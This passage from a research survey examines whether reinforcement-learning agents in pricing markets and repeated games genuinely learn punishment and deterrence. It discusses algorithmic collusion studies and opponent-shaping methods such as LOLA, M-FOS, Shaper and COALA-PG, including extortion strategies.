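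They also showed that a price war followed by a recovery can occur even when the firms' strategies are not an equilibrium. Suppose firms A and B both charge the low price only after A has undercut B. If an experimenter forces A to undercut, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. A loses by undercutting at any discount factor above 0.27. But B could undercut A in every period and A would never respond. To detect A's failure to respond, an experimenter would have to force each firm to undercut in turn.

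Another objection is that the learners also start a price war after a rival *raises* its price, as Epivent and Lambin (2024) found in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*. A firm has no reason to deter a rise that sends it more customers. In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues reply that grim trigger also punishes price rises, so the collusion is still genuine, but they concede that it is puzzling for trial-and-error learners to acquire this response. A firm that punishes every price change still deters undercutting, but the finding casts doubt on the idea that it learned to punish in order to deter it.

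Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, argues that the high prices and the apparent punishments have a common origin and that neither causes the other. Each firm estimates the value of its prices while its rival is also experimenting. These estimates may be far from what the prices earn once both firms settle on the ones they rate highest, but they persist because learning is slow and both firms stop experimenting at the same time. Lambin reports that prices also end up above the competitive level in a memoryless version of the 2020 market. Calvano and colleagues had found that memoryless learners earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid alone would produce, so the two sides disagree about the facts as well as their interpretation.

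In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, learners in the same market could see only their own past prices. They still learned to cut their prices for a while after departing from the high price, in effect punishing themselves. These cuts cannot be retaliation, because the learners didn't observe their rivals' prices.

### What the undercutter learns

The dispute over genuine collusion is mostly about whether the firm that might undercut has learned that doing so leads to a costly price war. An independent learner can learn this from its rival's current policy, just as a Q-learner learns to cooperate with a fixed tit-for-tat player.

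In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs in the 2020 market and then froze their policies. A forced one-period undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as in the original study. They then calculated each firm's best reply to its frozen rival, allowing any sequence of prices. Switching to it would have raised a firm's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and only 124 of the 2,048 firms were already playing a best reply. The average gain was still 10.4% in five pairs trained until their policies were stable, as in the 2020 study.

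These gains are far larger than the 0.2% loss that Calvano and colleagues reported. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the earlier calculation changed only one price at a time, in states the pair visited, and assumed that the firm then returned to its learned policy. A firm may lose by undercutting once and then returning to that policy, yet still gain from a longer plan that accounts for the rival's response. Learners try single undercuts many times while exploring, but they are much less likely to discover a longer plan because its value depends on entries for states the pair seldom visits.

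Lopes de Moraes and De Losso go further and conclude that the learners have no punishment mechanism. Some of their evidence does not establish this. In 914 of the pairs, every state led back to the same price or price cycle, so prices would recover after any disturbance. But two win-stay, lose-shift players also return to mutual cooperation from every state, and that policy deters defection at suitable payoffs. Deterrence depends on how much the undercutter loses before prices recover.

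They also matched the trained firms with a seller programmed to play grim trigger, and 77% of the firms undercut it within four periods. When they matched firms from different pairs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Both results show that the firms had not learned a general lesson about punishment. But an independent learner fits its policy to the rival it trains with, and that policy may work badly against any other, so the results leave open whether each firm's original rival deterred it.

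The evidence on newer algorithms is also mixed. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained neural-network learners that reached prices above the competitive level within about 50,000 periods. One-period undercuts were unprofitable in only 36% of the cases he tested, though the profitable ones usually gained very little. In simulations from *Collusion by mistake*, by Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, some more sophisticated algorithms exploited the seemingly collusive ones.

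The algorithms' designers may also have a reason to undercut. Carissimo and colleagues let two designers each choose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor, and judged each designer's learner by its average profit over 40,000 rounds. When each designer's choice was the best reply to the other's, prices were only slightly above the competitive level.

On this evidence, the learners in the 2020 market had usually learned that a single undercut is unprofitable, but they had not learned that a longer departure would often be profitable.

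### Why the punisher punishes

A firm that has been undercut may start a price war because cutting its own price then earns it more than holding it. So even if price wars deter its rival from undercutting, the firm may not have learned to start them for that reason.

The figures of Calvano and colleagues suggest that it does. After a forced undercut from a shared price of 1.78, the undercutter does not go straight back to 1.78. In the next period it charges about 1.56 on average. Putting these average prices into the profit formula gives:

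| Other firm's price after the undercut | Its profit in that period |
|---|---|
| 1.78 (forgives) | 0.204 |
| 1.54 (punishes) | 0.259 |
| 1.51 (best reply for that period alone) | 0.260 |

Punishing therefore earns about a quarter more than forgiving, and is very close to the most the firm could earn in that period. It probably helps in later periods too. If the firm kept its price at 1.78 while the undercutter charged 1.56, the next state would look like the result of another undercut, and both firms would drop to about 1.55. Forgiving would then only delay the recovery, as it does between two win-stay, lose-shift players. These figures are averages over many sessions, and individual policies vary. But if the averages are typical, the price war is a warning in Schelling's sense, because the firm would want to cut its price then even if this had no effect on its rival's later behaviour.

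Calvano and colleagues offer other evidence that the punishments serve a purpose. Across their parameter settings, harsher punishments correlated with higher profits, at 76%. However, they measured harshness as a percentage price cut, and the punisher's price fell to nearly the same level wherever it started, between about 1.53 and 1.59 for starting prices from 1.70 to 1.89. Pairs with higher prices therefore made larger percentage cuts, which would produce much of this correlation even if no algorithm had learned to punish more harshly.

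Prices in a price war are also close to 1.58, which den Boer and colleagues calculate is the best price against a rival that chooses at random. Both learners start with tables that favour this price in every state. Some punishments may therefore be left over from early training, as the retaliation of some tit-for-tat learners probably was in the prisoner's dilemma. This would help explain why the learners punish price rises as well as price cuts.

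In the two-price market with a discount factor of 0.95, grim trigger becomes an equilibrium only when the firms explore less than about 52% of the time, and win-stay, lose-shift only below about 29%. In the simulations of den Boer and colleagues, exploration fell to these levels after about 6,600 and 12,300 periods. Pairs began to adopt each policy only once it had become an equilibrium, as one would expect if the learners were simply finding best replies to each other's current policies. In this market, punishing a win-stay, lose-shift rival is worth 0.214 more than forgiving it, which is almost two thirds of what a firm earns in a period when both prices are high.

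A theoretical result in *Learning to Charge More* (2025) fits the same explanation. The paper describes Q-learning firms that use a pricing version of grim trigger and punish by charging the competitive price. Under the paper's assumptions, these policies are subgame perfect, so punishing is a best reply, as it is between two grim-trigger players in the prisoner's dilemma.

To show that a firm had learned to punish because punishment deters, a study would first have to find punishments that lower the punisher's return against its rival's current policy. If punishing raises that return, deterrence is not needed to explain it. Both firms would also have to keep exploring, because otherwise a punishment that lowers the return could persist merely because neither firm was still testing it.

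The study would then need a control in which punishment cannot influence what the rival learns. One could record every policy that a learning rival goes through in one session and replay the sequence against a new learner. The replayed rival would still react to prices, but its policy would change on the recorded schedule whatever the new learner did. If firms kept costly punishments against a live learner but dropped them against the replay, this would be evidence that they had learned to punish in order to influence the rival's learning.

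None of these pricing studies reports what the punisher would have earned by forgiving. Calvano and colleagues measured what the forced price cut cost the undercutter. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated what a firm could gain by replacing its whole policy. They have also published their trained tables, so anyone could now calculate what forgiving would have earned for all 1,024 pairs.

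## Learning rules that count the partner's next update

Twelve years before LOLA, 't Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré (2005), in *Learning from induced changes in opponent (re)actions in multi-agent games*, described how independent learners leave out the effect of their own actions on their partner's behaviour, and tried to account for it. They found the same omission in most multi-agent learners of the time, including those that modelled their partner.

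### A forecast from recent play

The learner that 't Hoen and colleagues built, StrOPM, has its roots in Q-learning. It keeps a running average of what each pair of actions pays and, for each of the four states, an estimate $\hat\pi_2$ of how often its partner cooperates there. It also compares each estimate with the one it held ten rounds earlier and assumes that the trend will continue for another round:

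$$\text{forecast}(s) = \hat\pi_2(s) + \frac{\hat\pi_2(s) - \hat\pi_2^{\text{ten rounds ago}}(s)}{10}$$

Before each round, the learner considers making cooperation slightly more likely in the current state, making defection slightly more likely, or changing nothing. It calculates the expected reward of each option over the next four rounds, using the forecast in place of the partner's current policy, and chooses the option with the highest expected reward.

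The learner's own action matters in this calculation because it affects which state comes next. If the partner has been defecting more and more after rounds in which the learner exploited it, the learner expects those states to get worse and has less reason to enter them. But the forecast only extends a trend, so it would be the same if the partner had drifted towards defection for some unrelated reason.

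The payoffs were 0.35 for mutual cooperation, 0.1 for mutual defection, 0.5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Pairs of StrOPM learners came to cooperate fully, apart from occasional exploratory moves. When 't Hoen and colleagues removed only the forecast, the pairs ended in mutual defection.

The cooperating learners also defected after CD, which 't Hoen and colleagues call a "threat" state. 't Hoen and colleagues describe the policy as tit-for-tat, but it cooperates after mutual defection, as win-stay, lose-shift does, whereas tit-for-tat defects. Retaliating against a partner who plays win-stay, lose-shift increases the learner's own reward even without a deterrent effect. So the comparison shows that the forecast led these learners to cooperate, but not that they had learned to accept a loss to deter their partners.

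### How LOLA calculates the influence

LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", replaces the trend with a derivative. Foerster and colleagues reach the rule in four steps:

1. The agent tries to maximise its return against the policy its partner will have after its next update, $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$, instead of the return against the present policy.
2. If the partner's step $\Delta\theta_2$ is small, this return is approximately $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$.
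3. The agent assumes that its partner is an independent gradient learner, which makes the step $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. This step depends on $\theta_1$ as well.
4. The agent differentiates with respect to $\theta_1$, including the $\theta_1$ inside the partner's step.

The result is

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

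The first term added is the independent learner's update, and the second is the influence term, now in matrix form. For two memory-one policies, $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$ contains one number for each of the partner's five situations, giving the agent's gain if the partner cooperated more in that situation. The last factor is a table of 25 numbers that shows how each of the agent's probabilities affects each part of the partner's step.

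One of the 25 connects the agent's cooperation after CD with the partner's cooperation after CC. It is normally negative, because a partner that can expect forgiveness has less to lose by defecting. The agent gains when its partner cooperates, so the product is also negative. Through this product, LOLA accounts for the deterrent effect of a threat and makes the agent less forgiving.

A smaller case shows the effect in numbers. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability $q$ whatever happens, while the agent cooperates with probability $a$ after its partner cooperated and $b$ after its partner defected. In the game Foerster and colleagues use, a player's own cooperation costs it 1 and its partner's cooperation brings it 2. Leaving out the opening round, the average returns per round at a discount factor of 0.96 are

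$$V_1 = -2 + 2q - 0.96\,[\,b+q(a-b)\,], \qquad V_2 = -2 - q + 1.92\,[\,b+q(a-b)\,]$$

With all three probabilities at 0.5 and a partner's step size of 1, the parts of the agent's update are:

| | Cooperating after C ($a$) | Cooperating after D ($b$) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct part | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Influence term | +3.84 | −3.84 |
| Sum | +3.36 | −4.32 |

An independent learner follows the first row and cooperates less in both situations. It ends up defecting after both C and D, so its partner has nothing to lose by defecting. LOLA raises $a$ and lowers $b$, which moves the agent towards tit-for-tat. Once $a$ exceeds $b$ by more than about 0.52, the partner's own gradient points towards cooperation.

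### What LOLA pairs learned

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents 50 times under each rule. In one version the agents used exact derivatives, and in another they estimated the derivatives from batches of 4,000 games.

| Pair | Average reward per round | Rate of tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, exact | −1.98 | 20.8% |
| LOLA, exact | −1.06 | 81.0% |
| Independent, estimated | −1.98 | 20.0% |
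| LOLA, estimated | −1.17 | 66.4% |

The 20.8% can't mean that a fifth of the independent pairs cooperated by playing tit-for-tat, because their average reward would then have been about −1.8. Foerster and colleagues also report that these agents learned to defect in every state. The rewards are therefore the safer evidence. The two exact rules differ only in the influence term, so the difference between their rewards directly measures how much reward the agents lose in this game without that term.

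In a separate experiment with exact derivatives, a LOLA agent played with an independent learner. The LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the independent learner −1.54. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.04 each, and two independent learners −1.99 each. An agent therefore did better using LOLA whichever rule its partner used, and an independent learner did better with a LOLA partner than with another independent learner.

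The Coin Game is a harder test, in which cooperating takes a series of moves. A red player and a blue player move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both players take every coin they can reach, they average zero points.

Independent learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's network parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. Without that access, when they had to fit a model of the partner to its observed moves, the figure was about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from taking coins at random.

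### What LOLA has to know

To calculate the influence term, a LOLA agent needs its partner's payoffs, parameters, learning rule and step size. A fitted model of the partner is a poor replacement for the real parameters. As Foerster and colleagues note, the units of a neural network can be rearranged without changing its behaviour, so the agent cannot work out the parameters from observed moves.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that the result of a LOLA update depends on how a policy is parameterized, even when the agents can see each other's parameters. They applied one update to each of two sets of weights that gave the same network the same policy, and got very different policies. A gradient step follows the direction of steepest improvement in parameter space, and that direction depends on which parameters represent the policy.

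How a policy is parameterized can determine whether LOLA learns to retaliate. Zhao and colleagues trained 20 pairs of agents in each setting and varied how much the players gained by cooperating. With one parameter for each state, well-tuned LOLA agents always found tit-for-tat. With neural networks, they failed to find it when the gains were small. In a third setting, raising the parameter for CD also lowered the log-odds of cooperating in every other state by twice as much. LOLA never found tit-for-tat in this setting, although the agents could still represent the same policies.

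Zhao and colleagues' test for tit-for-tat was lenient. A pair passed if it earned more than 80% of the best possible reward and each agent cooperated less than 65% of the time after its partner defected. In the game of Foerster and colleagues, an agent that always returns cooperation deters defection only if it forgives fewer than about 48% of defections, so some of the pairs that passed may have had threats too weak to work. Zhao and colleagues call the thresholds somewhat arbitrary and report the underlying probabilities.

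Their remedy, POLA, limits how much each update changes the agent's action probabilities, whereas LOLA in effect limits how much it changes the agent's parameters. In the ideal version, the agent assumes its partner updates in the same way, and the same policy always leads to the same new policy, however it is parameterized. Zhao and colleagues can only approximate this version, using many gradient steps and often many simulated games for each update. The approximation found tit-for-tat with both tables and networks, and it kept most of its success in the third setting.

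POLA agents with recurrent networks, which could use the whole history of play, nearly always cooperated with each other but mostly defected against a player that always defects. LOLA pairs often learned to defect unconditionally. POLA worked about as well when the agents had to model each other from observed moves.

However, if the partner is an ordinary gradient learner, its steps depend on its parameters, so a correct forecast of its next policy must depend on them too. Ideal POLA therefore achieves its consistency by assuming a partner unlike most real ones.

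### Two LOLA agents misjudge each other

LOLA assumes that its partner is an independent learner, so when two LOLA agents train together, both make a false assumption. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order version, which assumes that its partner uses LOLA. Against a LOLA agent, it scored −1.17 and its partner scored −1.14, both worse than the scores of two ordinary LOLA agents. Two second-order agents would again make false assumptions about each other, and the same problem would occur at every higher order.

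This mistake did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that it was disastrous in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −100.

A LOLA agent averaged a reward of 0.94 against an independent learner by driving straight, which taught the learner to swerve. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96. Each drove straight because its learning rule predicted that the other would learn to swerve, and the rule did not account for a partner driving straight for the same reason.

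### The partner's learning as one long game

LOLA also looks only one update ahead. Lu and colleagues avoid both this limit and the derivatives by changing what counts as a game. In their method, M-FOS, one step of the long game is a whole episode of the ordinary game. The state consists of both players' policies, the agent's action is to choose its policy for the next episode, and its reward is the return from that episode. After each episode the partner updates its policy by some rule $f$. The agent's aim is to maximise

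$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} V_1(\theta_1^t,\theta_2^t), \qquad\text{where}\quad \theta_2^{t+1} = f(\theta_1^t,\theta_2^t)$$

This sum includes both what the agent loses by punishing and anything it later gains from the partner's learning, so an ordinary learning algorithm can learn that punishing increases the sum. The agent learns from experience how its partner's policy changes, so it does not need to know $f$.

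This restores the stationarity assumption at the level of the partner's update rule, which stays the same even though the partner's policy changes from one episode to the next.

Lu and colleagues trained agents over long games of 100 episodes in the prisoner's dilemma. They used two standard methods, a policy-gradient algorithm called PPO and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to the best agents found so far. The table gives the average rewards per round, with M-FOS first:

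| M-FOS trained with | Against an independent learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.51, −2.14 | −1.03, −1.02 |
| Genetic algorithm | −0.75, −1.69 | −0.73, −2.09 |

LOLA scored −1.30 against an independent learner in the same experiments. In their main results, Lu and colleagues report only the better of the two methods for each partner, so their finding that M-FOS exploits LOLA comes only from the genetic algorithm. The result against independent learners holds for both methods.

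In the best run against an independent learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its partner had become cooperative, then alternated between taking advantage of it and defecting outright. A long horizon helps here because a rule that accounts only for the partner's next update leaves out the later gains that justify many episodes of preparation.

### What the long game costs

The agent now has to experience many complete courses of its partner's learning. Lu and colleagues used PPO with batches of 4,096 long games, so a single batch covered about 410,000 episodes. This was feasible in the prisoner's dilemma because they calculated each episode's return exactly instead of playing it out. In the Coin Game, the agents had to play out the episodes, so the researchers shortened the long game to 16 episodes of 16 moves each.

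The partner also has to return to its untrained state before every long game. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) calls this unrealistic where interests conflict, because a real adversary will not allow thousands of resets. An agent that meets its partner only once has to rely on what it learned from practice partners, which helps only if they learned in a similar way to the real one.

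The learning rule $f$ has to stay fixed for the same reason that Q-learning needs a stationary environment. If the partner changes how it learns, an agent can no longer tell from earlier long games what a punishment will achieve. The most obvious case is a partner that is also training with M-FOS. The two agents are then independent learners in the long game, so they face the original problem again there.

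Lu and colleagues managed this in practice by first training each M-FOS agent only against independent learners, then gradually replacing those learners with other M-FOS agents. The resulting pairs averaged −1.01 in the prisoner's dilemma, mostly by playing something close to tit-for-tat. The good result depends on the training schedule as well as the longer horizon.

### One agent with a long memory

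M-FOS uses one network to choose a policy for each episode and, in larger games, a second to play that policy. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) combines the two in Shaper, a single recurrent network that keeps its memory while the partner updates and clears it only when a new partner arrives. Shaper can therefore remember what the partner did earlier in an episode and how the partner has changed between episodes.

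In training, a newly initialised partner plays a series of episodes with Shaper, updating by a fixed rule after each one. Shaper's parameters stay constant until the series ends, when the training algorithm adjusts them to raise the total reward. The next series begins with another new partner.

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with finite episodes, Shaper averaged −0.1 a round against an independent learner, which averaged −2.8. M-FOS averaged −0.6 and its partner −2.3, while two independent learners paired with each other averaged −2.0 each.

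Khan and colleagues also tested Shaper with a partner that stops learning after two episodes. Such a partner can still react, but punishing it can no longer change its policy. Shaper had not encountered this in training, but it switched to defection, the best reply to the frozen policy. It averaged −0.8, compared with −1.25 for a version that lost its memory between episodes. This is what one would expect of an agent that influences its partner's learning only because doing so raises its own reward.

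A learner can also influence its partner without making a threat. In a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix they hold determines how they play when they meet. Shaper learned to collect nearly all the coins early on, especially the defect coins. This left its partner with cooperate coins, which the partner learned to use. Shaper earned 22.4 per episode and its partner 21.5, compared with 5.6 each for two independent learners. The method rewards any way of changing what the partner learns, and here limiting the partner's options worked.

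The same study's results make a high score in the Coin Game weak evidence that an agent has learned to retaliate or deter anything. The positions of players and coins often reveal who has just taken what, so an agent can respond to a defection without remembering it. An agent with no memory did about as well in the game as Shaper. Khan and colleagues also found that an experienced agent could reach every coin first, which left its partner with almost nothing to learn from. Zhou and colleagues saw M-FOS do this when they trained it on the game.

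### Adding a reward for retaliation

LOLA gives the agent a model of how its partner learns, and the value of changing the partner's behaviour then follows from the agent's own payoffs. M-FOS and Shaper agents learn from experience both how the partner learns and what changing its behaviour is worth. A simpler approach is to build retaliation into the agent's strategy.

Zhou and colleagues do this by giving an agent, the Reciprocator, an extra reward for repaying what its partner does to it. They first define the influence of an action as the difference it makes to the other player's expected return, compared with what the actor would do on average. The Reciprocator then keeps a balance, which rises when its partner helps it and falls when it helps its partner. Harm counts as negative help. In each round it receives the extra reward

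$$\text{balance so far} \times \text{influence of its present action on the partner}$$

Suppose both players have been cooperating half the time, and ignore later rounds. If the Reciprocator cooperates while its partner defects, it has helped its partner by 1 more than average and its partner has harmed it by 1, so the balance falls to −2. Defecting in the next round harms the partner by 1 and earns an extra reward of 2, while cooperating would earn −2. Before any weighting by the designer, retaliation's advantage is therefore 4, far more than the 0.92 an agent loses by retaliating once against a tit-for-tat partner. Retaliating also brings the balance back up, which keeps the Reciprocator from punishing forever.

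With exact returns, the Reciprocator averaged −1.03 against an independent learner, which averaged −1.06. Even M-FOS gained little against the Reciprocator, averaging −0.98 while the Reciprocator averaged −1.06. These results come from ordinary gradient learning, without a model of how the partner learns.

The agent learns how to retaliate, but it does not need to learn that retaliation deters its partner. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the agent maximises its reward, including the extra reward, within single episodes, whereas it benefits from the partner's learning in later ones. The extra reward works like the desire for revenge that Schelling discusses. The agent would keep receiving it even for punishing a partner that acts at random and never learns.

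The extra reward can also fade when the agent needs it. Once a partner cooperates predictably, its cooperation no longer differs from its average behaviour, so the partner's influence falls to zero. In one run against an independent learner, the Reciprocator then began to exploit its partner. The partner defected more, the extra reward returned, and cooperation recovered before the cycle began again.

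### Tit-for-tat between learning algorithms

In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché apply tit-for-tat to the way agents learn. They consider two people or organisations who each choose a learning algorithm to act for them. A player cooperates by choosing an algorithm that learns to maximise some agreed measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of both players' rewards, and defects by choosing any other.

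Their agent trains one policy to maximise the sum of the rewards and another, the punishment policy, to minimise its partner's reward. It also keeps two models of its partner, one of a learner following the cooperative algorithm and one fitted only to the partner's moves. After each episode of 20 rounds, the agent compares the two models with a statistical test. If the cooperative model fits clearly worse, the agent uses the punishment policy for the next episode.

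Pairs of these agents learned to cooperate in both the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. An agent also reached cooperation with an exploiter that simulated the test and planned to defect whenever it expected to escape punishment. Over 4,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, some exploitation was still possible. When the two designers chose their algorithms and test settings strategically, the punishing side's payoff averaged −1.23 and the other side's −1.08.

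Against an ordinary selfish learner, the agent kept punishing and earned little itself. Clifton and Riché expected this, because the threat is meant to deter the person who chooses the partner's algorithm. That person can foresee that a selfish learner will do badly, so the learner itself need not understand the threat.

Here the designers supply all of the deterrence. The agent learns how to cooperate, how to hurt its partner and how to recognise a defector, but it doesn't estimate whether punishing is worthwhile, because the designers have already decided that. The designers also have to agree on a measure of welfare, and each agent has to know the other's rewards.

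### A formula that stops punishing when it fails

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, also take the decision to punish away from the learned policy, but their rule checks whether punishment seems to work. In their games, an agent can fine another at a cost to itself. A separate network first learns which of the other agent's actions hurt it most, and the agent treats those as defections. It then fines them in proportion to their severity, with a probability that starts at 1:

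$$p = 1 - \text{share of past periods in which punishment failed}$$

Broadly, the formula counts punishment as having failed in a period if defections were still common and had not fallen. This is a rough, hand-written version of the missing credit, because it makes punishment depend on its apparent effect on the partner. The formula cannot separate that effect from other causes, so it also counts punishment as a success when defections fall for an unrelated reason.

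The mathematics shows why agents keep punishing despite the cost. Tang and colleagues analyse a public goods game with five players, in which contributing 1 to a common pot returns only 0.6 to the contributor. Each player who keeps the money pays a fine of $\delta$ to each of the four others' punishments, so the gain from contributing is

$$0.6 - 1 + 4\delta$$

which is positive if $\delta$ is above 0.1. The cost of punishing others does not appear, because a player bears it whether or not it contributes. The policy learns only whether to contribute. It cannot learn to save money by punishing less, which is what an independent learner would do. In the simulations, full cooperation took a fine of at least 0.3, or 0.2 if punishing was cheap.

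When the agents trained together, the adjustable probability made almost no difference. In the Coin Game they earned a total of 24.63 with it and 24.62 when they punished every defection, because partners soon learned to avoid the fines. It mattered against players programmed to always defect, which the agents gradually stopped punishing. Replacing the trained defection detector with an untrained one lowered the Coin Game total to 0.01.

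Tang and colleagues also gave several other learners a punishment action and left them to learn how to use it. Independent learners did not learn to punish effectively in any of the four grid games and kept taking each other's coins. This fits the argument that such learners account for the reward lost by punishing but not for the deterrent effect. But a learner with a separate punishment network, trained to maximise the whole group's reward, also failed. That reward included everything the group would gain from deterrence, so the learner must also have had trouble connecting a punishment with its later benefits.

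## Extortion or cooperation once influence is rewarded

Even if independent learners fail to cooperate because they cannot value deterrence, agents that can value it may not use it to sustain cooperation. M-FOS and Shaper, for example, both took most of the gains when they played an independent learner. Meulemans and colleagues worked out when rewarding an agent for its influence on other learners leads to one-sided gains and when it leads to cooperation.

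### Credit that crosses the partner's updates

COALA-PG is a policy gradient method for learning-aware agents. The agent and its partner play $B$ games in parallel. After each episode, the partner updates its policy from all $B$ games at once. Like Shaper, the agent has a recurrent network that retains information from earlier episodes, and it updates its own parameters only after many episodes.

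An ordinary policy gradient credits an action only with later rewards from the same game. COALA-PG credits it with

$$\frac{1}{B}\Bigl[\text{rewards in this game, rest of this episode} \;+\; \text{rewards in all } B \text{ games, later episodes}\Bigr]$$

An action in one game affects the other games only from the next episode onwards, when the partner plays the same updated policy in all of them. COALA-PG also sums the contributions of all the actions in the batch instead of averaging them. A single action has little effect on an update based on a large batch, so averaging would make the credit for influence vanish as the batch grew.

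Suppose that retaliating once lowers the agent's reward by 1, and that if the partner learned from this game alone, the retaliation would raise the agent's reward in later episodes by 3. With a batch of 16, the size Meulemans and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma, the later gain is only about 3/16 in each game. An agent that counts only the rewards from the game in which it retaliated gets −1 + 3/16, or about −0.81, and learns to forgive. COALA-PG counts the gain in all 16 games, for a total of −1 + 3 = 2 before the common factor of 1/16, so the agent learns to retaliate.

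The policy-gradient version of M-FOS averages the later rewards over the batch but counts the present loss in full, which again gives −0.81. In the experiments, it performed identically to a method that ignored the other games. An agent can therefore remember how its partner has changed and count rewards from many later episodes, but still undervalue deterrence by a factor of 16. Lu and colleagues had avoided this problem in the prisoner's dilemma by calculating returns exactly.

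### Extorting an independent learner

Meulemans and colleagues first studied memory-one policies with exact derivatives. They added 2 to each of the payoffs used by Foerster and colleagues; the figures below are given without the added 2. Learning-aware agents learned to extort independent learners that started from random policies, even when the learning-aware agents started by always defecting.

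Extortion here has a precise meaning, which comes from Press and Dyson. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts, they proved that a player with a suitable memory-one policy can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. For an extortionate policy in this game, the relationship is

$$\text{agent's payoff} + 2 = \chi\,(\text{partner's payoff} + 2)$$

where −2 is the payoff for mutual defection. The agent thus gains $\chi$ times as much as its partner from any cooperation between them. One such policy for each $\chi$ is easy to describe. The agent always defects after its partner defects, and after its partner cooperates it cooperates with probability $(\chi+2)/(2\chi+1)$. If $\chi$ is 1, this is tit-for-tat. If $\chi$ is 3, the agent returns cooperation five times in seven.

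The next table shows the average payoffs when the partner always cooperates. The last column gives the partner's net gain from cooperating once, at a discount factor of 0.96.

| Agent returns cooperation | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (tit-for-tat) | −1 | −1 | 0.92 |
| 71% ($\chi=3$) | −0.71 | −1.57 | 0.37 |
| 55% ($\chi=14.5$) | −0.55 | −1.90 | 0.06 |
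| 50% | −0.50 | −2 | −0.04 |

The threat is the same in every row because the agent always answers defection with defection. The rows differ only in how well the agent rewards a partner who cooperates. Down to about 52%, cooperating is the partner's best reply, so an independent learner will learn to cooperate. But it learns more slowly against a greedier agent. At 71%, the partner gains only 40% as much from cooperating as it does against tit-for-tat, so its updates towards cooperation are weaker.

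Meulemans and colleagues fitted Press and Dyson's extortion formula to the policies from 64 training runs. It matched them well but did not match random policies. *AI Finds A Way* reports that M-FOS agents had surprised the researchers by also finding this kind of extortion, about a decade after theorists described it.

An agent that values influence does not necessarily share the gains fairly. An extorted partner is still better off than it would be under mutual defection.

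### When two extortioners meet

Next, Meulemans and colleagues took two agents that had learned to extort independent learners and trained them against each other. Both became cooperative.

The figures in the table help explain this. If both agents return cooperation 71% of the time and never cooperate after a defection, mutual cooperation gives way to permanent mutual defection after about five rounds on average. Each agent also faces an extortioner, and the best reply to an extortioner is to cooperate. Cooperating once more gains either agent 0.37, whatever happened in the previous round.

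An independent learner's update is enough to find this improvement, and the agents used that update. When two learning-aware agents meet in this experiment, the method takes only the ordinary derivative, holding the partner's policy constant. Credit for influence had created the threats in the earlier phase, and in the second phase each agent learned to give in to the other's threat.

That second phase does not reward an agent for keeping its own threat. Cooperating is worth 0.37 after CD as well, so the ordinary gradient favours forgiving, just as it does against tit-for-tat.

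### Groups with and without independent learners

In a mixed group, the two phases happen at the same time. Each learning-aware agent plays both independent learners and other learning-aware agents, and its update is a weighted sum of the gradients from the two kinds of game. The gradient from games with independent learners pushes it towards extortion and maintains its threat. The gradient from games with other learning-aware agents pushes it to cooperate with agents that threaten it. Meulemans and colleagues found that the learning-aware agents in such groups learned to cooperate with each other.

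A group of only learning-aware agents stayed at mutual defection. These agents used the same method over the same horizon, but their partners updated their policies only after the period in which the agents collected rewards. The rewards therefore could not reflect what a partner had learned, so the agents were in effect independent learners again, with a gradient that held no information about how retaliating or rewarding cooperation would change anyone's policy.

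This result unexpectedly supports the main claim. The agents failed even though they were designed to value deterrence, because they saw no example of it in training. The earlier pair of extortioners did cooperate without independent learners present, but they had already learned their threats in the first phase.

Meulemans and colleagues also examined an agent that always defects. In a mixed group, its gradient is zero for every outcome except DC, where its partner has just cooperated and the agent has not. There the gradient favours cooperating, because rewarding a cooperative partner teaches that partner to cooperate again. Escape from mutual defection therefore begins with a reward. An agent that always defects makes no threat, because its partner cannot avoid the defections. Once the agent starts to reward cooperation, its remaining defections become a threat. In the mixed group, agents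 that started close to always defecting did escape mutual defection and eventually cooperated with each other.

Tit-for-tat was not stable there either. Agents that started with it moved to policies that taught independent learners to cooperate faster, though these agents still cooperated fully with each other.

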